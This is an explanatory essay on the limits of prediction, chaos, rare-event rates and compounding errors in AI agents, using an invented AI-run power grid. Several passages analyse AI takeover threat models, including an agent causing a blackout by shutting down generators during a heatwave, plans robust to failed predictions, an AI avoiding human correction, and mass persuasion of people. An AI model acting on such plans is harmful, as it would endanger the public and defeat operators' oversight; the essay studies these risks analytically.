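# The limits of prediction and rare catastrophic failures of advanced AI

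## What can fail to be predictable, and what counts as a rare catastrophe

Risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong with a system, how likely that is, and how much harm would follow. Engineers have long applied it to nuclear power stations, aircraft and buildings. Researchers now also apply it to artificial intelligence, because AI systems have begun to act on their own in software, companies and infrastructure. One central question is whether small, chance deviations in AI systems, and in the critical systems they run, can grow into very large failures, and how far anyone could foresee this. A deviation is a single action or output of a system that departs from what its operators intended, whatever the cause. Another central question is how much weight to give a small probability of catastrophe when safety effort is limited.

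Rarity and predictability are separate questions, because a rare event can be well understood. *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, from the United States Geological Survey, defines a 100-year flood as one that a river has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year. Hydrologists estimate that level from the yearly peak flows at a gauge. A town can use the estimate to decide how high to build its levee, even though nobody can predict the year of the next such flood.

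Other events are frequent but hard to predict. *Facing Complexity* (2011), an essay on prediction and adaptation, names road traffic as a system with limited predictability, although any large city has jams every day. Predictability also depends on what one is trying to predict. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) points out that the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, did not know which move their systems would make at each turn. The developers could still expect their systems to win most of their games.

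### Why predictions fail

Sometimes a prediction fails because small differences grow. Meteorologists know how the atmosphere works, but every weather forecast starts from slightly inaccurate measurements, and the inaccuracies grow until the forecast is useless. *Facing Complexity* attributes this limit to chaos, in which a system follows fixed rules but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI example. An agent, here a large language model that plans, calls software tools and acts over many steps, misreads something early in a task and carries the mistake into later steps. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) connects the limits of multi-step reasoning in AI with the finite time over which anyone can predict a chaotic system. The argument is formal, though, and a mistake that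 persists from step to step need not grow exponentially.

Randomness is another obstacle to prediction. No amount of study lets anyone predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time, on average. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, points out that more context or training data would not help a language model predict the toss either. Language models also add randomness themselves. A chatbot typically draws each next word from a weighted list of candidates, so asking it the same question twice may produce different answers. Engineers call this kind of uncertainty aleatory. It prevents us from predicting a single outcome, but we can still measure how often each outcome occurs in the long run.

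The remaining obstacle is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a man in Los Angeles who, if asked, would have said that of course it wasn't risky to reach into his mailbox, because he didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Anyone who had seen the snake could have told him. A language model is in a similar position when it lacks some fact or its information is out of date.

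People also know little about the AI systems themselves. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that most of the uncertainty about advanced AI comes from this lack of knowledge. The historical record is short, and outside researchers often cannot inspect the models. A more basic reason is that developers produce a model by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, so they have no blueprint from which to work out what it will do. Research could in principle remove much of the uncertainty, but Touzet and colleagues expect it to last as long as developers build AI this way, because methods for looking inside the models still give limited results and behaviour in a laboratory is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

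Ignorance can also take the form of a wrong model, and small errors in a model can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, work through a structure with an average strength of 50 units and an average load of 20. Both vary at random, with standard deviations of 10 and 4, and the structure fails whenever the load exceeds the strength. The probability of failure is 0.27 percent. If the true average strength is 45, a tenth lower, the same formula gives about 1 percent, which is nearly four times as high.

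In practice, uncertainty often combines randomness and ignorance. Wind loads on a building vary at random, as Li and colleagues note, but engineers know the pattern of variation only from limited records, so they are also uncertain about the pattern itself. How an uncertainty is classified also depends on who is modelling it. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. By that standard, a coin toss is aleatory for a gambler but might be epistemic for a physicist with a high-speed camera.

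The label is still useful because it points to a remedy. Lin and colleagues suggest that an agent missing a fact look it up or hand the decision to someone else, and that an agent with an accumulating error go back and plan again. They class a vague instruction with several valid readings as aleatory and recommend asking the user what was meant. That classification is a little awkward, since one question would remove the uncertainty, and it suggests that the categories are less settled for AI agents than for buildings.

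### Risk, expected loss and catastrophe

Knowing why a prediction might fail does not settle how much to worry about it. For that, risk analysts commonly start from a definition by Kaplan and Garrick, who break risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

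R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Touzet and colleagues apply the definition to AI and find that much of the published work on AI risk measures what models can do, such as how well they find flaws in software, which falls short of estimating risk. A capability is a source of danger, but a risk estimate also requires describing how that capability could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how large the harm would be.

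One objection to listing scenarios is that no list is ever complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents, worried about what its analysts had failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add an "other" category to the list, with its own probability. The main evidence about that probability is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This is a reasonable way to account for the unknown, but the strength of the evidence depends on the length of the record. A year or two of experience with a new kind of AI system is much weaker evidence about unlisted accidents than decades of reactor operation would be.

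*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) distinguishes two senses of likelihood, frequency (how often something happens over many repetitions) and probability (a degree of confidence based on the evidence). For rare events, Kaplan prefers to combine them by stating how confident one is in each possible value of the frequency. For example, one might say that an event happens about once in a thousand years, though it could be once in a hundred.

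Expected loss is the usual way to reduce a list of scenarios to one number. It is calculated by multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage and adding up the results. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains that if the probabilities are per year and the damage is in money, the expected loss is in money per year. Expected loss makes different dangers comparable, but Kaplan and Garrick distrust it because it treats a likely small loss and an unlikely huge one as equal whenever the products match. They prefer to describe risk as probability *and* consequence, and to keep the full list of scenarios.

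How large a loss has to be to count as a catastrophe is a matter of convention. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. The top level of their scale, "catastrophic", meant for example more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. They concede that these thresholds may not be equally grave, and note that an earlier forecasting tournament set the threshold at 800 million deaths. Two forecasts of "catastrophe" can therefore differ widely even when the forecasters agree about AI, because they have different events in mind.

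### An invented power grid

In a made-up example, AI agents dispatch power on a regional grid. They decide which generators run and how much each one produces. They take 1,000,000 actions a day, each with a 1 in 1,000,000 (10⁻⁶) chance of being a serious deviation. Operators nearly always contain a deviation, but it has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of spreading to other parts of the grid. A deviation that spreads has a 1 in 100 (10⁻²) chance of becoming a catastrophe. None of these figures is an estimate for a real grid.

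| Stage | Chance of reaching it | Expected number per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious deviation | 10⁻⁶ per action | 365 | 1 day |
| Spreading deviation | 10⁻⁴ per deviation | 0.0365 | about 27 years |
| Catastrophe | 10⁻² per spreading deviation | 0.000365 (3.65 × 10⁻⁴) | about 2,740 years |

Whether the catastrophe counts as rare depends on the unit of measurement. Its probability is one in a trillion per action and roughly 1 in 2,740 per year. If a hundred regions ran identical grids, one of them would suffer a catastrophe about every 27 years.

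The one deviation a day in the first row of the table is an average. Some days will have none, and others will have more than one. A single action goes well with probability 0.999999, so the chance that all of a day's million actions go well is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 0.37. That leaves a 63 percent chance of at least one deviation on a given day. In a typical year, about 134 days would have no deviations, another 134 would have exactly one, 67 would have two, and 29 would have three or more.

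This pattern is the Poisson distribution. Lancaster University's *Poisson random variables* derives it by letting the number of trials grow while the expected count, λ, stays fixed. The chance of no event then approaches e^(−λ), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ). With λ = 1, this is 63 percent. When λ is very small, it is almost exactly λ, so an expected 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year can be read as a yearly probability of 3.65 × 10⁻⁴. Similarly, a flood with a 1 percent chance each year should occur about 10,000 times in a million years, according to USGS's *100 year flood*, but not at regular intervals. If the years are independent, any given century has a 63 percent chance of at least one such flood, and two can come in successive years.

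The Poisson pattern requires events to be independent, meaning that learning that one has happened leaves the probability of another unchanged. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson random variables* states that each small slice of time must carry its own chance of an event, regardless of the others. Suppose that the grid's deviations all come from a software fault that appears on one day in every hundred and causes a hundred deviations at once. The average is still one a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day drops from 63 percent to 1 percent, and when the fault appears, the operators face a hundred problems together.

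Dependence between the stages matters even more. The chance that two events both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the conditional probability of the second, which is its probability given that the first has happened. Using the second event's ordinary probability instead is correct only if the two are independent. Lin and colleagues illustrate the error with an agent that must succeed at two steps, each of which has a 1 in 2 chance. Multiplying gives 1 in 4. But if both steps depend on the same coin toss and succeed on heads, the true chance is 1 in 2, and if one step needs heads and the other needs tails, it is zero.

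On the grid, this could make the estimated rate of catastrophes too low. Suppose engineers measured the 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading on ordinary days, but deviations mostly happen in heatwaves, when the power lines are already overloaded. If a deviation spreads 1 time in 1,000 under those conditions, catastrophes happen at about ten times the rate in the table. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when several parts fail at once for the same reason.

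We assume that a contained deviation costs $1 million, as does the occasional one that spreads but stops short of catastrophe. We assume that a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, ten times the financial threshold that Saeri and colleagues used. That is extreme for a power failure, but serious planning has included losses that large. In *Business Blackout*, the insurance market Lloyd's describes a fictional cyberattack on the north-eastern United States that damages 50 generators and leaves 93 million people without electricity. Lloyd's estimates the cost to the American economy at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the worst version.

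At these prices, contained deviations and catastrophes each cost an expected $365 million a year (for catastrophes, 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ a year times $1 trillion each). Judged by expected loss alone, the two deserve equal attention, but they would look very different to the people running the grid. If deviations are independent, the yearly cost of the contained ones would usually be within about $20 million of the average, so a finance department could budget for it. The expected $365 million from catastrophes would never appear as a yearly cost, and after ten years of operation there would be a 99.6 percent chance that the accounts showed no catastrophe.

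## How small differences grow, and what that limits

Mathematicians understand chaos better than any other obstacle to prediction, and they can often calculate how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), such a system follows fixed rules, magnifies tiny differences, never settles into a repeating pattern, and is nonlinear, meaning that effects can be out of proportion to their causes. A forecaster who knew the starting state perfectly could in principle predict everything that followed, but no measurement is perfect.

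### How an error grows

A simple rule can produce chaos. Take a number x between 0 and 1, calculate 4x(1 − x), put the answer back into the formula, and repeat. The table shows the results for two starting numbers that differ by 0.001.

| Step | Starting from 0.400 | Starting from 0.401 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.401 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 0.512 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
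| 6 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.358 | 0.137 | 0.220 |
| 9 | 0.919 | 0.474 | 0.445 |

The difference shrinks for a moment at step 4, but on average it roughly doubles at every step. Mathematicians write this kind of growth as

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

where δ₀ is the initial error, δ(t) is the error after time t, and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate. For this rule λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step, which corresponds to doubling.

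Many systems shrink small differences, so their λ is negative. If we replace the 4 in the rule with a 2, both starting numbers move towards 0.5, and after three steps they are only 0.0000001 apart. The same formula can be chaotic or stable depending on a single setting. We therefore can't tell whether a small deviation will grow or die out just from knowing that a system is complicated or that its parts affect each other.

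Even in a chaotic system, an error cannot grow for ever. Two numbers between 0 and 1 can never be more than 1 apart, and once the error is about that large, the forecast is no better than a guess. The useful question is how long the error takes to reach the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

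ChaosBook's *Chaos and what to do about it* (2008) gives the same formula, with the size of the whole system as the tolerance.

The horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so better measurement extends it only a little. Making the initial error ten times smaller adds 2.3/λ to the horizon, however accurate the measurement already was. For the rule in the table, that is 3.3 extra steps. An initial error of one in a thousand gives a horizon of about 10 steps, and reaching 20 steps requires an error of one in a million.

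### Twelve bounces of pinball

Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, worked through the example of an idealised pinball game, in which a ball moves without friction on a flat board among three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

If the ball's path passes a distance b to one side of a disk's centre, the ball hits the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. A small error in b changes θ by at least that error divided by R. The ball leaves the surface at the same angle it arrived, so its outgoing direction changes by twice as much as θ. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the sideways error is at least 2L/R times the original one. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every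 bounce.

An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. If the player's initial error is that small, after 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. The formula for the horizon gives the number of bounces for other initial errors:

| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
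|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4, predictable bounces. Measuring to the width of an atom instead of a millimetre is ten million times more accurate and adds ten bounces.

Heninger treats the size of an atom as a limit in principle, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which restricts how precisely an object can have both a position and a speed. This overstates the limit, because the principle allows much greater precision than the width of an atom for something as heavy as a steel ball. The roughness and vibration of real surfaces would probably limit precision before the uncertainty principle did. The conclusion changes little, however, because a player who could aim a million times more accurately would gain fewer than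 nine bounces.

### Why weather forecasts stop at about two weeks

In pinball, reducing the initial error always lets us predict the ball's path further ahead, with no mathematical limit on how far, but forecasts of the atmosphere may have such a limit. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains an argument for this that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm system double about every three days. Errors in the individual clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Since motions of all sizes affect each other, errors in the eddies eventually spoil the forecast of the storm.

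Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and treat the air inside each box as uniform. In the best global models in 2024, the boxes were about 10 km wide. Suppose that such a model gives accurate forecasts for 7 days, and that its operators buy a bigger computer and halve the width of the boxes. The model now includes smaller motions, but errors in those motions grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only half of the original 7 days. Halving the boxes again adds a quarter. Continuing for ever gives

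(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 days = 14 days

After ten halvings, the boxes would be about 10 metres wide and the forecasts would fall only ten minutes short of the 14-day limit, so making the boxes even smaller would be almost pointless.

Halving the growth time at each stage is a simplifying assumption. Palmer notes that a finite limit is consistent with how turbulent air distributes its energy among large and small motions. But when he wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion imply such a limit.

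Two weeks is only an average. Forecasters estimate how predictable the weather is on a given day by running a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states. The longer the runs stay close together, the further ahead they can forecast with fair confidence.

AI weather models are subject to the same limit, but their forecasts may not show it. Palmer describes a 2023 test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial differences between pairs of forecasts a thousand times smaller than usual. In physics-based models, the tiny differences grew rapidly, as Lorenz's argument predicts. In Pangu, an AI model trained on past weather, they didn't. Palmer's explanation is that the training data already contained large errors at small scales, so the model couldn't learn how tiny ones grow. Judging from Pangu alone, someone could conclude that the atmosphere is more predictable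 than it is. Newer models may behave differently.

### What forecasters and operators can still do

Averages and probabilities often remain predictable in chaotic systems. Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that after about ten days, a simulation of the atmosphere predicts the weather less accurately than the historical averages for the same place. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next spring, but the usual number of rainy days is easy to look up. Similarly, an engineer can estimate that a deviation in the invented power grid spreads about once in 27 years without knowing which deviation it will be.

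But averages are only reliable if they stay the same. Heninger and Johnson explain that in some chaotic systems the statistics drift unpredictably, or the system can settle into several kinds of behaviour depending on how it starts. A long record from one period is a poor guide to the next. This matters for AI because developers keep changing the systems and companies keep changing how they use them.

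Short-range forecasts also remain possible, and they can be useful even when uncertain. According to Palmer, relief agencies used to wait for a disaster before sending food and medicine, because they could not rely on a single forecast. They now choose a threshold in advance and send supplies when the forecast probability of extreme weather passes it.

Operators can also steer a chaotic system by correcting it constantly. Suppose Heninger's player could nudge the ball after every bounce, but could only measure its position to within a millimetre. The error would typically grow to 5 or 10 millimetres before the next correction, which is well within the radius of a disk. The player could keep the ball bouncing for as long as they kept watching and correcting it, which is longer than they could with atomic precision and no corrections.

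AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) states that the correction has to be fast enough and has to act on the thing that is going wrong. Suppose that an imbalance of 1 megawatt on the invented grid doubles every minute. Operators who respond after five minutes face an imbalance of 32 megawatts, and those who respond after ten face 1,024. Sensors ten times as sensitive would give them only 3.3 more minutes, so it may be better to spend the money on a faster response.

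Finally, people can avoid the chaotic region altogether. Heninger observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, so the ball spends little time among the bouncing disks. Engineers also try to design chaos out of their systems. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the example of city planners who try to keep traffic flowing smoothly.

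### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Some people worry about AI because they expect a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to predict and plan much better than people can. Heninger and Johnson question how large that advantage would be. They start from a thought experiment that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, in which a powerful enough mind knows the present state of the world and calculates its whole future. Chaos makes this impossible for any mind that relies on imperfect measurements. They therefore argue that on some tasks no amount of intelligence can raise skill above a low level, though they accept that on many others an AI could still do far better than people.

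In some stories, an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes its user's tone of voice in a later conversation. This sets off a long chain of events that ends with somebody building factories the AI can use to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this kind of plan ridiculous because the chain would at some point pass through something chaotic. That seems right, but AI Impacts also acknowledges that few people's worries about AI depend on such a story.

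In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at tasks that can be checked soon after they are finished, such as writing software or designing a bridge. But they argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns in running a company or a country, because so many people are involved and the results take so long to appear. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. In their view, the fully automated firm would have little or no advantage, and a long-term AI would similarly struggle to overpower people who had short-term AI systems to help them.

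Barak and Edelman's evidence includes test scores that the Swedish army collected from men who later entered various professions. Doctors scored 7.4 on average and economists 7.0, while chief executives of large companies scored 6.7 and mayors 6.2. Barak and Edelman take this to mean that intelligence matters less for long-term decisions. But chief executives' scores rose with the size of the company, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.7 in those with at least 250. If intelligence mattered less in jobs with more people and longer horizons, we would expect the scores to fall. AI Impacts suggests instead that chief executives may also need charisma, and that companies may accept somewhat lower scores to get it. In any case, differences among Swedish men are very weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

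One of their premises is also out of date. When they wrote in 2022, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful sequences of actions, had rarely succeeded outside games. AI companies now use it routinely to train agents that carry out long tasks on computers. This makes a future without capable long-term AI systems less likely, though it does not refute the claim about diminishing returns.

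The main objection to both arguments is that an AI would need only an advantage over the people trying to stop it and plans that still work when predictions fail, not the ability to predict everything. One reader who replied to Heninger and Johnson imagined an AI that could do the work of 10 trillion unusually clever people, each thinking 100 times faster than normal. The reader argued that this AI could not forecast next month's weather but would be far more capable than humanity is today. Similarly, the professional players in Heninger's own example beat amateurs at a chaotic game without predicting where the ball will go after a dozen bounces.

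An AI that measured the ball a thousand times more accurately than its opponent would predict only about four bounces further. In a contest such as a market or a battle, even that small advantage might be enough for it to act first.

A plan is more robust if its failed steps can be retried. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with a 90 percent chance of working. If every step has to work the first time, the plan succeeds only 12 percent of the time. If the planner can notice a failure and retry the step up to twice, each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and the whole plan succeeds 98 percent of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that failed ones do no lasting damage. On the invented grid, an agent trying to cause a blackout could wait for a heatwave and shut down several generators at once, rather than find a tiny action that would lead to a blackout through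 a month of accidents.

Chaos still makes robust plans harder to carry out. A planner that relies on constant correction has to stay in contact with whatever it is steering, and people may notice the repeated interventions or cut the connection. They can also make corrections of their own. In replies to Heninger and Johnson, some people argue that an agent being steered can keep adjusting, and that one small push is unlikely to have a lasting effect. An AI therefore has a reason to prefer surroundings that need less correction. AI Impacts suggests that any planner, whatever its goals, would tend to reduce the chaos around it, because a more predictable world is easier to plan in.

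Heninger and Johnson therefore establish that long plans are impossible if they depend on exact predictions and leave no room for correction. Anyone whose estimate of the risk rested on such plans should lower it. But most of the risk that people worry about comes from accidents and from plans that do not need such predictions. AI Impacts itself rejects Barak and Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. People do badly at many things that are perfectly predictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

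### Predicting and manipulating people

If human brains are chaotic, an AI might find people hard to predict and therefore hard to manipulate. There is good evidence of chaos in small parts of the nervous system. AI Impacts describes experiments on connected neurons from guinea pigs, in which small differences doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In another experiment, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamander larvae and people. Below 9 flashes a second, the retina responded to each flash in the same way. Above 9 it repeated its response only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 the response became chaotic.

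The evidence about whole brains is less clear. Researchers disagree about whether normal electrical activity recorded from the scalp is chaotic or merely noisy. During an epileptic seizure it is clearly chaotic, with differences that double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain* reports continuous recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 20 people over 3 to 12 days, as they slept, talked and used their phones or computers. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what they were doing, with short chaotic bursts when their behaviour changed. On this evidence, a person may be quite predictable for much of the day but much less so when switching activities.

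How long a copy of a brain would match the original depends on both the size of the initial error and how fast errors grow. AI Impacts argues that even the most accurate physically possible copy would stop matching within about a second, at least in the respects in which the brain is chaotic, but this confuses the rate of error growth with how far ahead the copy can predict. If a copy started with an error of one part in a billion, the error would have to double about 30 times to reach 100%. At the rate measured during seizures, this would take 9 to 15 seconds, which is still far too short for a manipulator to plan what somebody will do next week.

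An AI could therefore probably not manipulate someone by simulating their brain, trying thousands of messages on the simulation and picking the one that worked. But human fraudsters persuade people without simulating their brains. If a message persuades one person in ten, and an AI sends it to 1,000 people who decide independently, it will usually persuade between 80 and 120 of them, and the AI doesn't need to know which ones. AI Impacts acknowledges that statistical predictions about people may be possible, and says that it had not yet checked how far the most effective human brainwashing can go. Until someone does, chaos in the brain is a reason to doubt that an AI could precisely control a chosen person over the long term, but it gives little reason to expect people to resist ordinary persuasion.

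### Forecasting the effects of AI

People trying to foresee an AI's effects on the world face the same limits as an AI making plans. If markets are chaotic, a developer cannot predict how one trading agent's decision will affect them six months later, and more computing power would help only a little. AI Impacts is cautious about calling markets chaotic, because it is hard to distinguish chaos from noise in financial data. Traffic is a clearer case of chaos in human affairs.

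If the world is too chaotic for an AI to plan a catastrophe in detail, it may also be too chaotic for the AI's developers to be confident that they have ruled out an accidental one. Detailed stories about how a disaster would unfold deserve little confidence for the same reason. Chaos makes all these forecasts less certain, but it does not by itself make a catastrophe more or less probable.

Like weather forecasters and pinball players, developers and regulators can estimate how often failures happen, watch for early signs of trouble, and correct problems before they grow. They can also keep AI agents away from systems in which small errors grow too fast for anyone to correct. Operators of the invented grid need to contain each of the year's 365 deviations in time, and to notice when the chance of one spreading is no longer 1 in 10,000. They can do this without knowing in advance which deviation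 will be the dangerous one.

### Predicting a more capable agent

A separate argument is that people cannot predict the actions of an agent much smarter than themselves. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, saw this as a problem for novelists, who cannot write convincingly about minds far beyond their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, illustrates it with chess. Anyone who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the idea into a proof by contradiction. If a person could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

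A weaker chess player fails to predict a stronger opponent's next move because they lack the ability, not because of chaos. Both players can see the exact position of every piece, so there is no measurement error to grow. A stronger player or program might predict the move. In pinball, greater ability would not help a player who had to rely on the same inaccurate measurements.

Yampolskiy's proof concerns only the exact prediction of every decision, and an observer can often predict some decisions. For example, anyone can predict even a brilliant chess player's move when only one move is legal. Developers can also run a copy of an AI system in a test and see what it does without special insight into its reasoning, although the copy may behave differently in the real world.

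Understanding a decision is often easier than predicting it. Barak and Edelman note that chess experts often cannot explain an AlphaZero move when it is made but can see its purpose by the end of the game. They add that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. Physicists took centuries to arrive at quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it in a few terms. People might therefore be able to check an AI's plan that they could never have devised. This requires an honest explanation and a chance to see the plan before the AI carries it out, because understanding it later is little help if it has already caused irreversible damage.

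People's failure to think of a way for a very capable AI to cause a catastrophe is only weak evidence that there isn't one, just as an amateur's failure to see a winning move is weak evidence that a grandmaster has none. But this is not evidence that the AI would try to cause harm. An amateur can confidently predict losing to Deep Blue because its programmers built it to win and only one side can win a game of chess. A similar prediction about an advanced AI would require evidence about what it was trying to achieve, whether that conflicted with what people want, and what it had the means to do.

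## Where small deviations enter AI systems, and whether they add up

Chaos explains how a deviation can grow. In a language model, engineers can also trace where many deviations come from. The model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software uses the scores to pick the next token. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a single different token can change the rest of the answer.

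### Sampling, rounding, faulty chips and wording

The largest source of variation is usually deliberate. Developers use a number called the temperature to set how randomly the software picks tokens. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the software squares these probabilities and rescales them to total 100 percent, giving 98.8 and 1.2 percent. At zero, it always picks the more likely token.

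Variation between runs can decide whether a task succeeds. METR, a research non-profit, gives AI agents the same software tasks several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. On the remaining third, the result changed from one run to the next.

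Even at a temperature of zero, the same request can produce different answers, because computers round numbers as they calculate. BF16, a number format common in AI, keeps only two or three significant digits. It can store 256 and 258 but not 257, which is rounded to 256. If a computer rounds after every addition, (256 + 1) + 1 comes to 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) comes to 258. The order of addition affects the sum, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher.

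The order in which a chip adds numbers can change because servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the chip may use a different order for a different batch size. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes this explanation from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

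Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. When the lab made the chip add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

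Rounding can also affect whether an answer is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested four open models on mathematics and programming problems in 12 hardware and software configurations, always taking the most likely token. With BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percent between configurations, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, so an early difference can affect more of the text that follows. Neither this experiment nor the Feynman one measured whether rounding makes a model more likely to do something harmful.

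Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model. Thinking Machines Lab's method slowed it by 61.5 percent, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). LMSYS, which develops software for running language models, reduced the slowdown to about 34 percent. Its version can also replay random choices, so it works at temperatures above zero. Repeatable answers are no more accurate, but they let engineers reproduce a failure and look for its cause.

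Chips sometimes miscalculate without reporting an error, and the damage depends on which binary digit is wrong. If a fault flips the last digit of 0.5 in BF16, the number becomes about 0.504, which is no worse than rounding. If it flips the first digit of the exponent, 0.5 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An error that large often produces obvious nonsense, so a moderate error that leaves the output looking normal may be more dangerous. Operators can check for such faults by repeating the calculation on a second chip. This works much better if the system gives identical results every time it runs the same calculation, since otherwise harmless rounding differences also make the two results disagree.

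Users also word the same request in different ways. Even a system that always gives the same answer to the same input may respond differently to each wording, and it may comply with a harmful request in one wording that it would refuse in another.

### When errors add up

Most of these differences do not affect whether a task succeeds. Some do, and a long task gives them more opportunities. If each step has a probability e of an error that ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is

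(1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right would fail most 100-step tasks. A longer task gives it more chances to make an error, and no single error has to grow, as it would in a chaotic system.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster in some tasks, an agent completes more tasks without a mistake. Suppose an agent errs on 1 percent of steps on average, but only in the half of its tasks that it finds confusing. Its error rate is then 2 percent per step on those tasks and zero on the others, so it would complete 57 percent of 100-step tasks, compared with the 37 percent that the formula gives.

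The formula also assumes that nobody corrects an error. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors in ten, an error rate of 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 1,000, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Programming suits this kind of correction, because an agent can run its code and see whether it works. But an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may test its work against the same misunderstanding and find nothing wrong.

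On the invented power grid, at least one serious deviation occurs on 63 percent of days. Without correction, the daily chance of a deviation spreading could be that high. Operators correct nearly all of them in time, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 10,000.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that compounding explains why agents fail more often on longer tasks. His data came from METR, which measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, not how long the AI takes. METR fits a curve to each agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

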